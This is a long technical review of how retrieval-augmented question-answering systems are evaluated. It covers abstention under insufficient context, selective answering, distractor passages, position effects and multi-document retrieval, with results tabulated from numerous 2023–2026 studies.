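The 35% to 62% range probably would not carry over to a company's private files. On the 115 hand-labeled items, which the researchers chose to be difficult and dependent on context, the five models they tested correctly answered only 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient text. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.4% of those questions incorrectly and declined 50.0%, while GPT-4o answered 15.4% incorrectly and declined 61.5%. These rates come from 52 questions, so one answer changes a rate by about two percentage points.

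### Whether passages make models decline more or less

The study's most cited result is that retrieval made models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues call this paradoxical and suggest that any context may make a model more confident.

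Declining less often is not a fault in itself, however, because every question in the study has an answer and retrieval often supplied it. The paper doesn't name the dataset behind these rates, but Gemini's 100% matches its closed-book result on FreshQA, where the text was sufficient for 77.4% of questions. If the rates are from FreshQA, declining 18.6% of questions with retrieval is roughly what a user would want. Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, which imply that Claude answered more than half the questions correctly with retrieval on all three datasets.

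Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result, with Gemma giving wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first rate covers all the questions, while the second covers only those whose passages were insufficient, which are probably harder. The prompts also matter, because the study's main prompts for answering from passages never mention declining to answer, and one requires the reply to end with "The answer is:".

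RepLiQA gave the opposite result. Monteiro and colleagues took the questions in its first batch that the invented documents can't answer, about 21% of the 17,955, and asked several models each question with and without the document. Every model replied "unanswerable" more often with the document. The two designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Joren and colleagues | Monteiro and colleagues |
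|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | All of them, each with a known answer | Only those the document can't answer |
| Best behavior once text is supplied | Answer if the text is sufficient | Always decline |
| Subject | Public facts | Invented people and events |
| Prompt with text mentions declining | No | Yes |

Fewer refusals in the first study and more in the second could therefore both be improvements. RepLiQA's comparison is also flawed, because its two prompts differed in more than the document. Both allowed "unanswerable" as a response, but the prompt without a document described the model as an "expert all knowing genius", which may have encouraged guessing. The prompt with a document described it as a research assistant and told it to use only the text.

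*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern things added to the game's wiki after March 31, 2025, while the retriever could search only pages from before that date. One asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only other materials. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item wasn't recognized in the game and would therefore provide 0 points. This counts as an error because the older pages can't show that an item doesn't exist today.

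They tested 27 models, some with and without a reasoning mode, for 40 configurations in all. Retrieving five passages once significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40, which agrees with RepLiQA. But when models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the rate fell significantly in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger and newer models were not reliably better at abstaining correctly.

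Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, that search can reduce abstention. Their unanswerable questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", are themselves faulty, so searching can't help. With up to ten searches allowed, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell from an average of about 52.7% to 50.2%, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

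Declining more often can also lower a model's score. *MuninAI* (2026) compared answering from five retrieved abstracts with answering from no text, and reports that retrieval lowered the score by 0.21 for Qwen3.6 and 0.18 for Qwen3.8. When the search missed the right document, these models responded that the information was unavailable, although they sometimes answered the same questions correctly from memory when given no abstracts.

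### Telling newer models to decline

How often a model fills gaps in its source material with unsupported claims depends heavily on whether the prompt tells it not to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions, such as one about tuition, living costs and the right to work for a student moving abroad, and supplied reference material that covered only some of the parts. Without instructions about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

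Both models still sometimes made the material sound stronger than it was. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". Haiku 4.5, judging its own answers to covered parts, flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% of the same answers. The study is a pilot with 30 cases, and one person wrote both the cases and the grading rules.

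Instructing a model to abstain works less well when the missing information is harder to notice. In their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues told 12 open models with at most 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Many of the insufficient document sets covered the right people and events but lacked one necessary fact. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain works well for small models when evidence is missing, but not when a passage contains a plausible false answer.

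Some models decline questions that they could answer from the documents. Itai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of such questions in LIT-RAGBench, averaged over Japanese and English, while GPT-5 declined 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the model that correctly abstained on every item with contradictory evidence. An ordinary reading test has no questions on which declining earns a mark, so this caution would only lower the model's score.

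### When the lower-scoring reader is better

This bias can reverse the ranking of two readers. Suppose a retriever supplies sufficient context for 60 of every 100 questions. Reader A answers 95% of those correctly and never declines to answer. Reader B answers 90% of them correctly and usually declines when the evidence is missing. On the other 40 questions, A guesses correctly 12 times and B twice.

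| Out of 100 questions | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, context sufficient | 57 | 54 |
| Wrong, context sufficient | 3 | 6 |
| Right, context insufficient | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong, context insufficient | 28 | 3 |
| Declined | 0 | 35 |
| Right overall | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong overall | 31 | 9 |

A scores higher than B on the reading test, 95% to 90%, and also has higher end-to-end accuracy. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, A averages 0.69 − 0.31c per question and B averages 0.56 − 0.09c. These are equal when 0.13 = 0.22c, or c is about 0.59. B is therefore the better reader when a wrong answer does more than about 0.59 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as is surely the case for a question about a drug dose.

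Better retrieval weakens the case for B. If the context were sufficient for 90 of 100 questions, and each reader performed as before on questions with and without sufficient context, A would get 88.5 right and 11.5 wrong, while B would get 81.5 right and 9.75 wrong. B would then be better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than four times the credit for a right one.

Under the same scoring, a reader with probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer a question only if p is at least c/(c + 1). Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, scored three commercial RAG products with c = 4, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. They uploaded the same 1,000 documents to each product and asked 1,000 factual questions three times. Of these questions, 18 turned out to have no answer in the document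 collected for them.

| Product | Right | Declined | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score with wrong answers at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI's, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai's, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Google's product led on accuracy and OpenAI's on the penalized score, although the gap between their penalized scores narrowly missed statistical significance. The score counts any answer to the 18 uncovered questions as wrong, even if it is true, and more than half of the Google product's answers to them were true. Without that rule, OpenAI's product would still lead at c = 4, by about 0.87 to 0.85, but c would have to be nearly 2 for it to overtake Google's. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and their product was the only one of the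 three that wasn't explicitly told to decline, so its refusal rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

### Selective answering

Declining to answer whenever the rater finds the text insufficient would throw away many correct answers. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o would lose about 34 of its 71 points of accuracy. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a method they call selective generation.

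1. The system estimates the model's confidence. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether each was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the most likely answers and a probability for each.
2. FLAMe, a rating model with 24 billion parameters that is cheaper to run than Gemini, labels the text sufficient or insufficient. It reads the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and calls the whole sufficient if any chunk is.
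3. A logistic regression combines the two into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong, P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficient))), where "sufficient" is 1 or 0 and the researchers fit the three weights to data.
4. The system declines if that probability is too high. Moving the cutoff changes coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right.

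Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. On HotPotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 27B when the system answered only the questions it was most sure of, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero. It answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so its confidence already provided most of the useful information.

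Training a model to decline to answer worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on MuSiQue examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model declined 11.8% of test questions and got 59.4% wrong. The two versions fine-tuned this way declined only 1.2% and 2.2%, and got about 75% wrong.

A system can also check whether the evidence is sufficient before the reader writes anything, which avoids generating answers it would discard. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a small scorer that ranks sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the same task. The scorer takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU.

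Yes-or-no sufficiency labels count a passage as insufficient even if it is accurate and narrows the answer down without settling it. *CLADE* (2026) found that the partial relevance of such passages is enough to stop models from abstaining. A doctor who asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies may get similarly incomplete records that cover only the first two.

In Rashtchian and Juan (2026), *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, the system searches again instead of refusing to answer when the sufficiency check fails. One component compares the retrieved text and a draft answer with the question, identifies what is missing, and has the system search for it. In the doctor's case, it would trigger a new search for "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document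 collections. Those questions all have reference answers, so the result doesn't show what the system does when no collection contains the answer. In that situation, extra rounds of retrieval made most of the models in *DeclineCraft* less likely to decline to answer.

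## One right passage among many similar ones

When a retriever does find sufficient text, it usually returns it with other passages on the same subject. A gold-passage test leaves those other passages out. DrQA scored 20 points lower when given the right article instead of the right paragraph, which could have been because the article was longer or because it contained competing sentences. Repantis and colleagues at Meta designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

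### Same length, weaker competition

They took SQuAD questions and cut the passages into 50-word snippets. In the gold-only condition, the reader saw only the gold snippet, the one with the answer. In the hard condition, the gold snippet sat at a random position among the 19 other snippets that BM25 ranked highest for the question. The far condition kept four of those 19 and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked snippets from the same collection. A filter excluded any distractor that contained the reference answer. The hard and far prompts had the same number of snippets and nearly the same length, about 1,500 tokens, but the far distractors competed less with the gold snippet.

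| Reader and score | Gold only | Hard | Far | Gain from hard to far (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | +6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Phi-2, token F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | +0.057 (0.016 to 0.099) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | +4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, token F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | +0.068 (0.015 to 0.122) |

Since the length and number of snippets stayed the same, the gains probably came from weaker competition. The interval for Qwen's gain in exact match just includes zero, but its answer inclusion rose by 9.0 points, with an interval of 2.5 to 15.5. The intervals are wide because the test was small. Repantis and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but every percentage is a multiple of half a point, which suggests there were 200.

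The swap recovered only 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost, and 4.5 of Qwen's 29.5. The rest of the loss can't all be attributed to length, because the far prompts still contained four strong distractors. The experiment didn't include a prompt with 19 weak distractors, which would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of the strong distractors.

With 80-word snippets, the gain for Qwen shrank to zero on exact match and 0.020 on F1. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text that supports the answer, which makes the right snippet easier to recognize. There was also almost nothing to recover, because Qwen's score fell only from 31.0 with the gold snippet alone to 29.5 with 19 hard distractors. The gold-only score was 20 points higher with 50-word snippets, which the researchers had centered on the answer, cutting away most of the surrounding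 text. A RAG system can't cut its chunks that way because the answer's location is unknown.

Snippet length also affects how well a reader appears to handle distractors. Repantis and colleagues define retention as the score with a given number of distractors divided by the gold-only score. Qwen retained 77% of its exact-match score with 79 distractors when snippets were 80 words long, but 43% with 19 distractors when they were 50 words long.

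The experiment covers two small models and one dataset, and its matched comparison uses only a keyword retriever.

### Competing text and total length

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied both prompt length and the share of hard distractors for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions. Prompts ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and hard distractors made up 0% to 80% of all distractors, with easy ones making up the rest. With no hard distractors, accuracy fell from 89.0% at the shortest length to 87.0% at the longest. With 10% hard distractors, it fell from 89.5% to 72.5%.

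A fixed percentage of hard passages means far more competing text in a long prompt than in a short one. The table below therefore regroups the results by the approximate amount of hard text, assuming that hard and easy passages are about equally long.

| Hard text (tokens) | 4K prompt | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 3,200 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 | |
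| 6,400 | | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| 12,800 | | | 78.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| 25,600 | | | | 71.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Along each row, the prompt grows at least fourfold and accuracy falls by at most 5.5 points from the first figure to the last. In the 32K column, accuracy falls by 16.5 points as the amount of hard text increases from none to 25,600 tokens. For this model, the amount of competing text mattered more than the total prompt length.

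Length alone can still lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. "Retrieval" in their title means that the model can recite the information word for word, not that a search engine found it. Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was just blank spaces. When the researchers hid the filler from the model's attention, leaving only the distance between the information and the question, Llama and a small Mistral model still lost between 7.9 and 50 points at 30,000 tokens, depending on the task.

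Larger commercial models' scores fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on simple sums, 1.0 point on multiple choice, 3.1 on coding and 7.0 on math problems. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and improved on math. Most of these tasks require working something out, which may be why length lowered scores more here than on Natural Questions.

A simple remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant text, then answer in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about documents.

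### The distractors that real retrievers return

Competing passages that a researcher selects may be harder or easier than those a search returns. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how distracting retrieved passages are. They gave a model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacked the answer. A passage's distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of that reply, and they called passages that scored above 0.8 hard distractors. With vector-based retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results.

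A single hard distractor can lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was about 80% accurate when it read one relevant passage and four weakly distracting ones. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the hard one was the third passage, and by about 7 when it was the last, next to the question.

Better retrievers returned more relevant passages and also more distracting ones. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reached the same conclusion about strong and weak retrievers. In the formula for overall accuracy, a better retriever therefore raises P(sufficient) but may lower P(correct given sufficient). Overall accuracy can still rise. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly with five passages from BM25 and 68.0% with five from a vector-based retriever.

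Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotPotQA and ASQA. Each model answered without documents and then with 5 to 100 retrieved chunks of Wikipedia in three different orders. Cao and colleagues defined three measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them.
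- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer with k documents is at least as good as with every smaller number tested.
- Retrieval order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores that one question gets under the three orders.

If a judge marks each answer right or wrong, a question scores 1 on order robustness when all three orders give the same result. If one order gives a different result from the other two, σ is 0.47 and the question scores 0.06. An order robustness of 80% therefore means that changing the order changed the result for about one question in five.

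All 11 models scored above 80% on every measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Average accuracy generally rose as the models received more documents. These results are more reassuring than those from constructed distractors, but the measures are lenient. An answer that is wrong both with and without documents counts as "at least as good", so a model that got every question wrong would score 100% on all three. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was more robust than the 70-billion one, mainly because the larger model knew more answers without documents and so had more correct answers to lose when documents were added.

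Averages also hid losses on individual questions. Mistral Large answered about 14% of questions correctly without documents but incorrectly with them, and keeping those correct answers would have raised its accuracy by 12 points. Showing models their own unaided answer with the documents made them more robust but could limit their best accuracy. The study compares mixed passages with no passages, so it doesn't show how far a model's accuracy with mixed passages falls below its gold-passage score.

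Distractors written to mislead lower scores far more. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write distractors for existing test questions. On MuSiQue, adding one lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3% to 37.4%, whereas an unrelated document lowered it only to 85.0%. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 85.0% to 64.3% and DeepSeek R1 from 80.0% to 67.2%, reversing the order of the three models. On another question set, SealQA, the written distractors lowered Gemini's score by only 1.6 points. These figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary search results, but they show that a ranking of models on clean input may not hold when the other passages are misleading.

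### Position effects since 2023

Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the position of documents in the prompt a standard concern in RAG. It found that models used a document best when that document came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using 20 documents per question and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, which is small enough to be chance. Models that reasoned at length before answering scored nearly the same at every position. Gaps tended to be wider in other languages, and DeepSeek-V4's was 6.2 points in Arabic. The other 19 documents were random, so the test varied the right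 document's position but gave it little competition.

Results for single planted facts mostly agree. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 of its test facts wherever they appeared, even close to the model's input limit. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports similar stability for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. But in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required an inference dropped to nearly 50% when the relevant fact was in the middle of the text.

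Position effects also occur when the surrounding text resembles the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a math problem among other math problems. With solved problems as filler at 64,000 tokens, moving the target from the end to the middle changed accuracy by at most 4 points for three of four newer models, but the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32. With unsolved problems as filler, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. Each condition had only 50 problems, and the models had to work out which problem to solve, a difficulty that RAG prompts usually avoid by putting the question last. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the target problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their normal accuracy.

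In working RAG pipelines, the order of retrieved passages seems to matter little. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in five ways, including orders designed to exploit each model's preferred positions, and none did significantly better than random shuffling. They argue that retrievers rank both relevant passages and hard distractors highly, and that the preferred positions amplify the effect of both.

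### How much of the score survives

The most direct evidence on current models comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on charts, tables and mixed layouts in PDF files. Nine models answered 1,452 questions from images of the gold pages, the top three pages a retriever found in the document, or every page.

MUSE Glimmer 30B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on gold pages (73.9% and 74.0%), but on the top three retrieved pages they scored 66.4% and 59.4%. Both models used the same retriever, so failed searches can't explain the difference. Sourati and colleagues then looked only at questions for which the top three included every gold page, leaving out the chart questions, whose documents have a single page. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from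 it.

On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points, but they lost 35 to 39 points when the search missed a gold page.

| Reader | Starting input | Input with competition | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B | One 50-word gold snippet | 19 highly ranked snippets added | 28.0 and 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32,000 tokens, no hard distractors | Same length, 80% hard distractors | 16.5 |
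| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Gold pages | Top three pages, including the gold pages | 19.9 and 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Gold pages | Top three pages, including the gold pages | 1.9 to 4.2 |

The rows come from different tests, so only the last two are directly comparable. Small open readers can lose more than half of their gold-passage score when similar passages surround the right one. The strongest models of late 2026 mostly keep their gold-page score if the search finds the right page, at least with three pages. Those three models scored 2.3 to 4.8 points below their gold-page results when they read every page of the document.

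A small loss doesn't prove that a reader is strong. Gemma 3 12B lost only 2.1 points between gold and retrieved pages, but it scored just 39.1% with the gold pages. A team can measure the loss for its own reader by running its reading test twice, once with the gold passages alone and once with each gold passage among its retriever's top-ranked passages.

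## MultiHop-RAG and questions that need several documents

Even the strongest reader models of late 2026 do much worse when a search misses a page they need, and this happens far more often when a question needs facts from several documents.

In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, the question is which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. Answering it requires two lines of the text, one about Himalaya Inc. launching a device called FitBand and another about the company being based in Mumbai. A reading test gives the model both lines, but a retriever has to find them, and the line about FitBand doesn't mention Mumbai.

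If a question needs three facts and the retriever finds each with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it finds at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) and all three 22% of the time (0.6³). An evaluator who counts a search as successful when it returns at least one of the facts would report 94%, although the reader model would have complete evidence for only 22% of the questions. To supply all three facts 90% of the time, the retriever would have to find each one 96.5% of the time.

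### Some of the evidence or all of it

MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark from 2024, consists of 609 news articles and a set of questions, most of which depend on two to four facts from different articles. Banerjee and colleagues cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of up to 256 tokens and searched them with a vector-based retriever. They checked which facts the retriever returned for each of the 2,255 answerable questions.

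| Passages retrieved | Questions with at least one needed fact | Questions with every needed fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

For the benchmark's "inference" questions, which chain facts together, ten passages held every needed fact only 8% of the time.

The missing fact often doesn't resemble the question. In the same researchers' test with the vegan Stuart and the fish dish brandade, the question mentions brandade but not Stuart or vegans. When the two sentences were placed in a million characters of book text, a vector-based retriever had to return 920 lines, about a fifth of the text, to ensure both were included.

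As Banerjee and colleagues point out, the last column of the table limits accuracy only if every marked fact is necessary and the benchmark's makers marked every passage that holds a needed fact. News articles repeat one another, so a reader can probably find some missing facts in unmarked articles.

### Three strong readers on 50 questions

Banerjee and colleagues then had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answer 50 of the questions and cite their evidence. In one condition, the models read passages from a search of all 609 articles. In the other, they read every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 others, for a total of about 58,000 tokens.

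| Input | Questions with every needed fact | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passages | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
| 10 passages | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 50 passages | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 200 passages | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Needed articles guaranteed | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

With ten retrieved passages, the models scored 26 to 34 points lower than when they were guaranteed the needed articles. Those gaps are too wide to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. One answer changes a score by two points, and the 95% interval around GPT-5's 60% runs from about 46% to 74%. The sample was also easier for the retriever than the full set, where ten passages covered every fact for only 19% of questions.

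The retriever also had to pick from 609 articles, while a model with the guaranteed articles had only about two dozen to look through. The gap therefore partly reflects the difficulty of finding the right articles, and Banerjee and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that long inputs are generally better than retrieval.

The models answered many questions correctly without complete evidence. With four passages, GPT-5 had every fact for 14% of questions but answered 58% of all questions correctly. Even if it got all of that 14% right, it must have answered at least half of the questions with a missing fact correctly. It may have remembered the news, found the fact in an unmarked article or guessed. A reading test leaves out questions with missing facts, but with ten passages they make up 81% of the full set. Two readers that differ by five points on complete evidence and are otherwise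 equal would therefore differ by only about one point in the accuracy of the whole system.

Two hundred passages contained nearly as much text as the guaranteed articles and covered every fact needed for 90% of questions, but the models still scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with the articles. The questions with missing facts could account for at most 10 of those points, and the models answered many of those questions correctly. Some of the loss probably came from reading fragments out of order, though the sample is too small to be sure.

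A larger test used 200 questions and three open models. When the models didn't have to cite evidence, they scored 27.5 to 35 points lower with ten passages than with the guaranteed articles. With the guaranteed articles, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 75.5% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.0%. With 200 retrieved passages, Nemotron scored 51.0% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 67.5%. A team that tested the two models only with the articles supplied would have judged them about equal.

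### A tie that came from refusals

Banerjee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which both conditions used the same pool. They built a dataset called QASPER-MP from QASPER, a set of questions about language processing papers, with evidence paragraphs marked by experts. QASPER's questions assume that the reader knows which paper they concern, so "What evaluation metrics were used?" is ambiguous when there are several papers. The researchers added a short cue to each question, either an author's surname or two or three words from the title, and put each paper among ten others.

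Each model read either all eleven papers or three paragraphs retrieved from them. Of the 50 questions, 38 were answerable and 12 were not. GPT-5 scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1, and "Unanswerable" scored 1 on the 12 unanswerable questions. The table shows Sonnet 4.5's scores, calculated from its average on each kind of question.

| Sonnet 4.5 | All eleven papers | Three retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
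| Marks on the 38 answerable questions | 22.5 | 19.5 |
| Marks on the 12 unanswerable questions | 7 | 10 |
| Total out of 50 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Answerable questions it refused | 7 | 14 |

The totals are equal even though the search often missed the evidence. When it did, the model saw three unrelated paragraphs and reasonably replied "Unanswerable". That reply was wrong for 14 answerable questions but right for 10 of the 12 unanswerable ones, so the marks gained on the unanswerable questions made up for those lost on the answerable ones. A program that always replied "Unanswerable" would get 12 marks.

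On the answerable questions alone, all five commercial models did better with the whole papers, averaging 0.59 to 0.70 marks per question against 0.47 to 0.51 with the three paragraphs. Regrouping the paragraphs under their paper's title and abstract helped four of the five, but none did as well as with the whole papers.

The tie in total scores did not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.65 with the papers and 0.50 with the retrieved paragraphs, even with the unanswerable questions included. In a larger run with 200 questions, Nemotron did worse with retrieved paragraphs on both kinds of question. But even where the totals tied, people would receive very different answers. Someone who asks about a particular paper and reads "Unanswerable" will conclude that the paper doesn't cover the matter, when in fact the system failed to find the relevant paragraph.

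The researchers then made the search harder by having the retriever pick ten paragraphs from all 281 papers in the collection. It found all the marked evidence for 43.5% of the 200 questions. Putting each paper's title in front of its paragraphs before computing the vectors raised that to 61.0%, because a cue from the title could now match every paragraph of the paper. With the same readers and prompts, GPT-5's average on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61 and Sonnet 4.5's from 0.49 to 0.59, compared with 0.76 and 0.62 when they read whole papers. Across the five models in this run, the change recovered about half the loss from reading retrieved paragraphs instead of whole papers, an improvement that a team testing only its reader would have missed.

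### How much of the loss belongs to retrieval

The results in Banerjee and colleagues' *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* support the title's claim more strongly on one test than on the other. The table splits the points that three models lost into those they regained when given the full sources and those they still lost. For QASPER-MP, it covers the 38 answerable questions in the three-paragraph condition, with average marks converted to a 100-point scale.

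| Test and model | Lost with retrieved passages | Regained with full sources | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHop-RAG, GPT-5 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| QASPER-MP, GPT-5 | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| QASPER-MP, Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 8 | 41 |
| QASPER-MP, Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 17 | 34 |

On MultiHop-RAG, where the retriever searched a much larger pool, giving the models the full sources recovered more than 60% of the loss. On QASPER-MP, where the pools matched, it recovered between a sixth and a third, and the models still lost more than a third of the marks with all the evidence in front of them. Some of that remaining loss may come from the marking, and finding a paragraph among eleven papers is harder than reading a gold passage. Even so, it is too strong to say that reading wasn't a problem on QASPER-MP. The large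 models Joren and colleagues tested also made errors when given sufficient text, and on MultiHop-RAG the models' answers were correct much more often than they were both correct and fully cited.

Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025), in *M4-RAG*, also name retrieval quality as the main bottleneck. They tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions about pictures from many cultures. On the CVQA question set, the models scored 94% to 99% when given an ideal passage, but 62% to 74% with the better of two retrievers that searched using both the question and the picture.

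That gap exaggerates what better retrieval could achieve, because a language model wrote the ideal passages after seeing the correct answers, and a retriever can't expect to find text written that way. The largest model in each of the three main families also did about as well with no passages, at 72% to 74%, so retrieval barely affected those models' scores.

For the second set, WorldCuisines, the ideal passage was a human-written description of the dish in the picture. Even with this description, accuracy was only 57% to 80%, although some questions were deliberately misleading. Gemma 3 27B scored 78% with the description, 64% with retrieved passages and 66% with no passage. On this set, the reader model's errors and the retrieval failures therefore reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

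Anugraha and colleagues also had a model rate the retrieved passages for relevance from 1 to 5. When the passages were highly relevant, the models corrected 80% to 90% of the answers they had got wrong without passages. When the rating was below 2, they kept only 40% to 60% of the answers they had got right without passages. Larger models kept more of their right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones. When the researchers translated the ideal passages from English into languages with few resources for training models, one model's accuracy on CVQA fell by 32 points although the facts were the same, a drop that an English reading test would not have shown.

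### Judging the system by its retriever

If retrieval decides so many answers, a team could test the retriever alone and use its score to predict answer quality. This has problems similar to those of using a reading score. Retrieval researchers usually have people mark which passages are relevant, then compute a measure such as precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant. Another common measure, nDCG, gives each relevant passage less credit the lower it ranks, then divides the total by the score of the best possible order.

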